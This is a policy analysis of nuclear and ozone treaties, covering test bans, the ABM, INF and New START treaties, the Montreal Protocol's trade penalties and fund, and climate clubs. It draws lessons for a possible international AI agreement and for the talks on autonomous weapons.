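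The vote also kept the treaty's strongest check, on-site inspection, out of use. Once the CTBT is in force, its members can send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event if 30 of the 51 states on its council agree, but until then nobody can demand a visit. A network of stations already monitors for explosions, and 293 of the planned 321 had been certified by the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The network can very probably detect a test of more than one kiloton anywhere, but smaller tests are harder to identify.

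President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty but never had enough votes in the Senate. In 2023 President Putin revoked Russia's ratification, saying this put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does.

### The testing moratorium in 2026

Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The United States stopped testing in 1992. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The test ban treaty, though not in force, has thus had a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke while it was in force.

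The older nuclear powers have had their own reasons to stop testing. They can maintain their warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. The United States, which conducted more than half of all tests, also has the most data. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. For the older nuclear powers, the moratorium resembles an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment, since states that no longer need tests give up little by forgoing them.

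An understanding like this can collapse once a government believes others are cheating. An earlier moratorium, which began in 1958, ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how doubts about verification and pressure at home had already weakened the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

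On 30 October 2025 President Trump called for American tests "on an equal basis", claiming that other countries were testing. His energy secretary denied that any nuclear explosions were planned. In 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026). Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty.

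A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, used this possibility to argue against a test ban in 1958. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test.

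Kimball cites a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that explosions of less than ten tons would help experienced nuclear states little, if at all, in designing new warheads. If so, the tests that are hardest to detect are also the least useful. This is a good reason not to answer a suspected small test with a real one, although a government may care more about the broken promise than about what the other side learned from it. Kimball suggests placing neutron detectors at test sites, to show that experiments produced no chain reaction, and adding seismic stations nearby. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for talks that could include such measures.

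An American planning document from February 2026 calls for carrying out Trump's nuclear testing order before the end of 2028. A simple test to make a political point would take six to ten months to prepare. As of October 2026, the United States had not conducted a nuclear test under the order.

### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union also signed treaties limiting their missiles and missile defences. Three important ones have ended since 2002:

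| Treaty | Main limit | End |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | two missile defence sites each, later one | American withdrawal, June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | American withdrawal, August 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each | Russian suspension, February 2023; expiry, February 2026 |

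The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences because a country that feared its missiles would no longer get through might build more of them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration also wanted a military advantage from the treaty.

President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. He said that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against states such as North Korea and Iran. The evidence for an urgent threat was disputed. American intelligence agencies had estimated in 1995 that no new country would be able to hit the mainland United States with a missile for 15 years. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld said that a country could do so within five years of deciding to build such a missile. North Korea fired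 a rocket over Japan a few weeks later but did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017. Critics also doubted that missile defences would work.

Missile defence had been a Republican cause since President Reagan. Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary, wanted to leave the treaty, while the secretary of state, Colin Powell, was more willing to negotiate changes with Russia. Many Democrats opposed withdrawal, and 32 members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that Bush needed the consent of Congress. A judge dismissed the case. In practice, a president can withdraw from a treaty without a vote in Congress, even though joining one takes the votes of 67 senators.

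China opposed the withdrawal. It was not a party to the treaty but had benefited from it, because it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and even a small defence might stop many of them. President Putin called the decision a mistake. The day after it took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he blamed the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

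The ABM Treaty is a difficult case for Coe and Vaynman's view of domestic politics. Satellites could monitor the treaty without inspectors. The United States left because its government no longer wanted the limit on missile defenses, and it did not justify leaving by accusing Russia of cheating.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty depended on inspections because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. The United States first proposed visits "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in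 a later book that political change at home can make arms control possible, and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev seems a good example.

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had tested it beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which was legal for some missiles, and to a shorter range from a mobile launcher. They argued that the tests together had produced a banned mobile missile. Russia said the missile's range was 480 km and displayed its canister, but observers could not determine the range from the canister. NATO governments accepted the American account, though the United States never published the underlying intelligence.

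Russia complained in return that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but sixteen days after the treaty ended, it used a launcher of the same family to fire a cruise missile more than 500 km. The evidence against Russia was stronger because it concerned a missile Russia had deployed. Routine inspections might have settled both disputes.

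Both countries had factions that disliked the treaty for reasons unrelated to cheating. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had called for leaving it years earlier, and Republicans in Congress had funded research on a new missile. Russian leaders had complained since the 2000s that their neighbours could build weapons that the treaty barred Russia from building. China, which was not a party, had the most to lose by joining. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would ban more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles. Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced the withdrawal in 2018.

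### New START's suspension and expiry

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, far more than the seven that Khrushchev had refused. To win the Senate's approval, Obama promised to spend heavily on modernising the American nuclear arsenal. President Biden extended the treaty in 2021 by the five years its terms allowed. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

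Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, saying that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. The United States denied that its rules prevented the visits. Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023. Ukraine had attacked Russian nuclear bomber bases, with Western help according to Putin, and he objected to letting Americans into them. Russia did face a trade-off between transparency and security, although it had created that trade-off by starting the war. Both houses of Russia's parliament approved the suspension within a day. The treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States called the step legally invalid but soon withheld its own data. Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

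In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump declined and said he wanted a broader agreement that included China (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Many Republicans and some defence experts wanted room for a larger US arsenal to deter Russia and China at once, while supporters of arms control wanted to accept Putin's offer. China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was building more quickly, but the United States and Russia each had more than 3,500, and China says they should cut first. Waiting for China therefore left the two largest arsenals without limits.

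The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This fits the INF Treaty, which the United States left five years after accusing Russia of violating it, but not the ABM Treaty, which the United States left while Russia wanted to keep it.

### Signed but not ratified

At an April 2026 research event at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues tried to measure how often states sign arms treaties without ratifying them. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, they used a database of 128 agreements and defined each agreement's "ratification gap" as the share of its signatories that had not ratified it. The gap was 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which 33 states had signed but not ratified.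 It was 100 per cent for the 2015 Iran deal, but only because the negotiators had designed the deal to avoid ratification. Some of these figures are out of date. For example, UN records now list 25 states, not 33, that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it.

The team then tested whether a treaty's gap was related to its number of verification mechanisms, its provisions for compliance and disputes, or whether it had more than two parties. None had a statistically significant effect. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which is consistent with Bernauer and colleagues' finding that monitoring does not deter members. But a count of mechanisms is a crude measure of intrusiveness, since one surprise inspection can reveal more than several written reports. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics probably explains the gap, but they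 based this on earlier research and cases such as the Senate's 1999 vote, and did not test it with their data.

The CTBT looks like a success by the measure Andersson Sundén and colleagues use, since only 9 of its 188 signatories (about 5 per cent) have not ratified it or have revoked their ratification. The measure excludes India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed. It also gives Tonga the same weight as the United States, although the treaty's rule for entry into force does not. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that strict inspections might deter more participants in AI than in arms control, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules.

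## The ozone treaty: how payments and trade restrictions brought every state in

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. The Protocol took effect within sixteen months, while the nuclear test ban still can't take effect until nine more states ratify it. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the Protocol, as *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes, and none has left.

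### The terms of membership

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required 11 ratifications to take effect, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these substances in 1986. Without the consumption threshold, 11 small countries could have bound themselves while the large producers continued as before.

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also listed products containing the banned chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would no longer buy from non-members. A non-member that could show it was meeting the same limits was exempt, so the restrictions targeted only free riders. When members later added chemicals by amendment, a state that had not accepted the amendment counted as a non-member for those chemicals.

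Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay their cuts by ten years. The delay did not persuade China and India to join. They wanted to bring refrigerators to hundreds of millions of homes and blamed rich countries for the damage so far. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay developing members' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Economists call such transfers side payments. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 members had paid in $2.27 billion, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

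The treaty also makes poorer members' duties depend on funding. A developing country that cannot comply because the funding is inadequate can say so, and the other members may not start proceedings against it until they have considered the complaint.

*Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries could have demanded more, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement unstable. The second point has some merit, since a country that builds CFC factories during the delay can charge more for closing them. China's CFC production grew in the 1990s, and in 1999 the fund agreed to pay it $150 million to shut down the industry. But China closed its main plants in 2007, well before the 2010 deadline.

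In the original 1987 treaty, rich countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but by 1992 they had agreed to end it by 1996. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds of them vote to do so, including a majority of developing members and a majority of the others. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification.

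### Why DuPont changed its position

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The industry had resisted limits since 1974, when two chemists first warned that the gases could destroy ozone. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In September 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group backed an international limit.

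European producers, led by ICI in Britain and Atochem in France, still wanted little more than a cap on production capacity. Their factories were running below capacity, the European Community exported about a third of its output, and they suspected DuPont of having substitutes ready to sell. The British and French governments largely sided with their companies in the negotiations.

DuPont had commercial reasons to break with other CFC producers and support a treaty. An environmental group had sued the American government to force it to regulate CFCs, and DuPont would have lost foreign customers to ICI and Atochem if limits applied only in the United States. A treaty would bind those companies too. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and a treaty that closed the CFC market would create one for substitutes, which cost more to make and would attract few customers while CFCs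 were legal. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes.

Competition seems to explain why DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, but new evidence of ozone loss seems to explain why it went further in 1988. The company still opposed a complete phase-out when governments signed the treaty, and in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over much of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

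The United States also had reason to act alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, even if no other country followed, American cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists this, the available substitutes and a strong scientific consensus as reasons why ozone was an easier problem than its scale suggests.

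### A tipping point at 25 members

A trade ban changes the result in the earlier example of 100 countries, where restraint costs each country 3.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. Without penalties, only four countries join. Suppose now that each outsider loses 0.1 for every member, because every member refuses to trade with it. A country deciding whether to join faces these payoffs:

| Other countries already in | It gets by joining | It gets by staying out |
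|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 26 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 89.1 |

A country does better by joining once more than 25 countries belong. Each new member then makes staying out worse, so membership spreads to all 100. In the end, no country faces the penalty because all have joined. A member that left would see its payoff fall from 96.5 to 89.1.

The ban cannot start this process on its own. A group of four is still stable, because a fifth country does better by staying out. An entry-into-force threshold can solve this problem. If the treaty binds nobody until 27 countries have ratified it, early ratifiers do not risk being among the few that bear the cost while others wait.

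The ozone treaty's trade restriction seems to have put more pressure on outsiders to join as membership grew. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member shrank the market open to outsiders until countries had little choice but to join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that the restriction made early ratifications prompt later ones. It is harder to tell how much the restriction contributed compared with the fund, because both applied to developing countries at the same time. China and India joined only after the members had promised money.

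### What the penalty costs the members

The example assumes that members can punish outsiders without hurting themselves, but a trade ban usually hurts both sides. If each member also loses 0.1 for every country outside, the tipping point rises from 25 to 62. With 62 other members, a newcomer would gain 63 from the restraint of all 63 members, lose 3.5 from its own restraint and lose 3.7 in trade with the remaining 37 outsiders. That leaves 55.8, the same as it would get by staying out.

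Barrett and Dannenberg find the same pattern when non-members retaliate against tariffs with their own. The tipping point is then always more than half of the other countries, so a government that thinks each of them has an even chance of joining will stay out.

A threat may also be hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the members. Once a country has decided to stay outside, punishing it leaves each member 0.1 worse off and may achieve nothing. The ban on CFC trade with non-members was more believable because it also helped the members. Without it, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty (leakage), and members would have lost their factories without saving the ozone layer. Barrett thinks this made the threat credible enough that members never had to carry it out. Members had also originally planned to ban goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such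 as electronics cleaned with them, but they dropped the idea after experts judged it impractical.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested such links in a laboratory with German students. Groups of five could make the benefits of trade depend on contributions to a common good. In one version, the benefits of trade were small and a single vote could create the link. All 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half cooperated. In another version, the link needed four votes out of five, and those who voted for it had to contribute. Three-quarters of the groups adopted it, and those groups cooperated. Students playing for small sums differ greatly from governments, but the result supports the ozone treaty's use of a threshold.

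### Kyoto without penalties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for developing countries. In July 1997, before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

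The Kyoto Protocol's threshold for taking effect then weakened the treaty. The protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. With the United States out, the remaining large emitters could demand concessions in return for ratifying. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests, and Russia already had permits to emit far more than it did. The protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

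Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its government said compliance would have meant buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of foreign permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the end of the period for meeting the target.

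The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But Barrett pointed out in 2008, before Canada left, that a country could avoid this by demanding a looser target for that period or by missing its target again. The economist William Nordhaus blamed Kyoto's failure on the same weakness in a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), an international research institute in Austria: "There were no penalties for dropping out."

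Penalties were only part of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. Cutting carbon emissions means changing how a country makes its electricity, steel and cement, while replacing CFCs mostly meant using different chemicals. Barrett grants that the conditions for protecting ozone were "unusually favourable".

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) generalised the trade penalty. Each club member would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

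The calculation for the United States, with a carbon price of $25 and all other rich countries already in the club, gives these annual gains and losses in billions of dollars:

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one.

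Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. Regions where cutting emissions was expensive were the hardest to recruit. South Africa, which has a carbon-heavy economy, joined in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff, and Canada joined in 88 per cent.

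These results depend on a favourable assumption about who pays. In the American example, the United States gains $36.7 billion a year from trade by joining, because it can then charge tariffs on the countries still outside. The model assumes that a small tariff benefits the country imposing it and that nobody retaliates. In the 100-country example, if members gained even 0.03 for each outsider, joining would leave even the first country better off and there would be no tipping point.

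Nordhaus would change international trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that governments would keep a promise not to retaliate, since the expectation of retaliation stops them from imposing tariffs in the first place. This seems to be the proposal's main weakness, because a large economy outside the club, such as the United States or China, could do serious damage by retaliating.

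Nordhaus also leaves out side payments, arguing that they make coalitions unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two countries can upset any new division in the same way. The ozone fund largely avoided this problem, probably because it paid the agreed costs of particular projects rather than dividing up the whole gain.

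### The hidden emissions of CFC-11

Penalties for outsiders do not stop members from cheating. By 2010 all members were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mostly in insulating foam, except for a few permitted uses. In 2018 American government scientists reported that since 2012 its concentration in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production.

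Remote stations could measure the world total of CFC-11 but not locate its source. Two stations closer to industry, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded spikes of the gas when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such change, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers then used weather data to simulate the plumes' paths, as they explained in Dialogue Earth.

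The resulting paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019), found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, probably from unreported new production, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and *The New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas (University of Bristol, *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*).

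China closed some illegal plants and tightened its inspections. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall. The other members did not impose trade penalties. Publicity and pressure seem to have been enough, perhaps because the culprits were private companies and China's government had little to gain from protecting them.

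However, the system took six years to detect the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and scientists never traced the source of much of the increase outside eastern China. The Conversation (2019) pointed out gaps in the monitoring network. The delay did limited harm because ozone loss depends on total emissions, which already included more than 300,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in the late 1980s.

### Would the method work for AI?

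DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers substitutes. A frontier developer under a compute cap could sell cheaper or more efficient models, but they would not fully replace the more capable ones it had agreed not to train. Few developers would therefore gain from a cap as DuPont gained from the ban.

A trade penalty may also be too small to outweigh the cost of restraint on AI. In the 100-country example, a loss of 0.1 per member can hold the treaty together only if restraint costs less than 10.9. Above that, a country does better outside even when the other 99 belong. Nordhaus's model shows the same limit at a carbon price of $100. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its military position would probably put up with a 10 per cent tariff.

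Withholding advanced chips could be more effective than general tariffs. An outsider needs the chips to train the models that the agreement limits, so a ban would weaken a free rider as well as punish it. Members would have a reason of their own to keep the ban in place, as they did with CFCs. Because a few places, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands, control essential steps in making the chips, a small group of governments could impose most of the penalty without waiting for dozens of others to join. Finke expects that a member might leave an AI agreement if, for example, an outsider obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit. An effective chip ban would make that less likely.

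But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, under rules it has changed several times. The threat of a ban therefore puts less pressure on China than on a country that can buy chips freely. The United States could offer to lift the restrictions if China joined, but members could not easily get the chips back if China later left. Each restriction also gives China another reason to build up its own chip industry. Chip makers would lose sales without gaining a new product, so they would be more likely to oppose the ban than the CFC producers were.

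Restricting chip supplies would be least useful against the United States. American companies design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off American developers, because Taiwan relies on American arms and the Netherlands on its alliance with the United States. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty as it stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the members would have little to threaten it with. The United States would also have a veto if the treaty, like the ozone treaty, had a two-thirds threshold for taking effect, in this case based on the world's AI computing power, because it hosts far more than a third of that power.

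Payments look more promising for countries without frontier AI developers. Like the developing countries in 1990, these countries would give up options they have barely begun to use, and members of the agreement could offer them computing time or access to advanced models in return. A fund the size of the ozone treaty's could not compensate the United States or China, where a single large data centre can cost more than rich countries paid into that fund in its first sixteen years.

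Governments dealing with ozone had time to start slowly. Their first agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, only committed them to research and cooperation, and they added limits later. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for this approach and that restrictions should apply from the start, with members working out later when to relax them. Binding votes like those on CFC limits would help an AI agreement keep up with the technology, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

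Cheating would also be harder to detect under an AI agreement. The Korean and Japanese stations could measure China's emissions without its permission because the wind carried the gas to them. A data centre's buildings and heat may be visible from space, but observers cannot tell from them whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The ozone layer could also withstand six years of undetected cheating by a few factories, whereas a single hidden training run might be enough to defeat an agreement on AI.

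## Talks on military AI: consensus rules and pledges without the major powers

The main talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. A text can pass without every state voting for it, but it fails if any state objects. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote.

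### How consensus works in Geneva

The convention contains general rules, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Members have adopted five protocols, including one on landmines and a ban on blinding lasers, but none since 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes a proposed protocol could let the others adopt it and stay out. A government that blocks a protocol presumably expects to be harmed even if it stays out, for example because the protocol would give its weapons a bad reputation.

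Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. The United States and Russia both accepted a common description of autonomous weapons and the need for human control and judgement to comply with the laws of war.

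The final report left out a good deal that earlier drafts had contained. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil's delegate said the report had dropped a requirement that autonomous weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

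### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A review conference in November 2026 was then to decide what to do with the report. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft of a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed finishing one by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations a year for two years.

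Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority then backed Schialer's plan, but by Saturday morning almost nothing remained of it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

| When | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or only "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or only an "instrument or instruments" |
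| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected a bargaining tactic Putnam describes, in which a negotiator gains by claiming to be unable to make concessions. Either way, the treaty's supporters needed Russia's consent to get any mandate, so they weakened their offer each time Russia refused.

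Under the decision of 21 November, the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and any of them can block that decision too. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). One diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* took some comfort from the short deadline and because a protocol "remains a possibility". That limited optimism seems about right, since a week of negotiation only moved the experts' task from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating an instrument.

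### What the main governments want

The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September its delegates said the experts needed more time to work out how the existing laws of war apply, and suggested specialist subgroups and a mandate of several years. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that humans must keep control but would let each state decide how.

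China says it supports developing new rules if everyone agrees to them. For years it has said it could accept a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the banned category very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that can change their own behaviour in unexpected ways. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China. India also wants more discussion before any negotiation. It warns against stigmatising new technology and against a second set of rules made elsewhere, and its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities".

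Supporters of a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for prohibiting those that target people directly and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

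The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The figure for the first vote comes from the United Nations, the second and third from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the last from Løvold.

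| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | a UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | talks in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | move to negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support hardly changed as the requests became more demanding. But an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, which helps explain why 163 states voted for one though only 98 were open to a binding treaty.

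The opponents changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, while China, Israel and North Korea abstained and the United States voted in favour. In 2026, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence and planning. No state can block a REAIM text, because the hosts draft it, consult the others and invite whoever agrees to endorse it. Endorsement is a political promise with no legal force.

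| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | a short, general call to action | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | a more detailed blueprint | about 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of 85 present | no | no |

The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Israel attended but did not endorse the text. At A Coruña, most of America's larger allies signed without the United States. The 35 endorsers there included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

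The texts became more specific. The Seoul blueprint covered risk assessments and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The A Coruña principles added clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her account would fit Bernauer and colleagues' finding that specific obligations deter states.

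In November 2025, three months before A Coruña, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution mainly arranged three days of talks, so more demanding wording cannot explain why the American position changed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The Biden administration had helped promote voluntary rules of this kind, but the Trump administration objected to what they might lead to.

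China's case is different because it dropped out at Seoul, before the American government changed. It can hardly have objected to the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which it agreed on with the United States two months later. It may have preferred to deal with the United States directly, or in forums where it had more say.

That leaves some two dozen smaller countries. More than 160 governments voted for the UN resolution that the United States opposed, so most had not turned against the subject. The resolution asked less of them than the 20 principles did, so wording probably mattered more for these countries. But delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing anything. Nobody has published a country-by-country account that would separate the two causes.

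### Treaties among willing states

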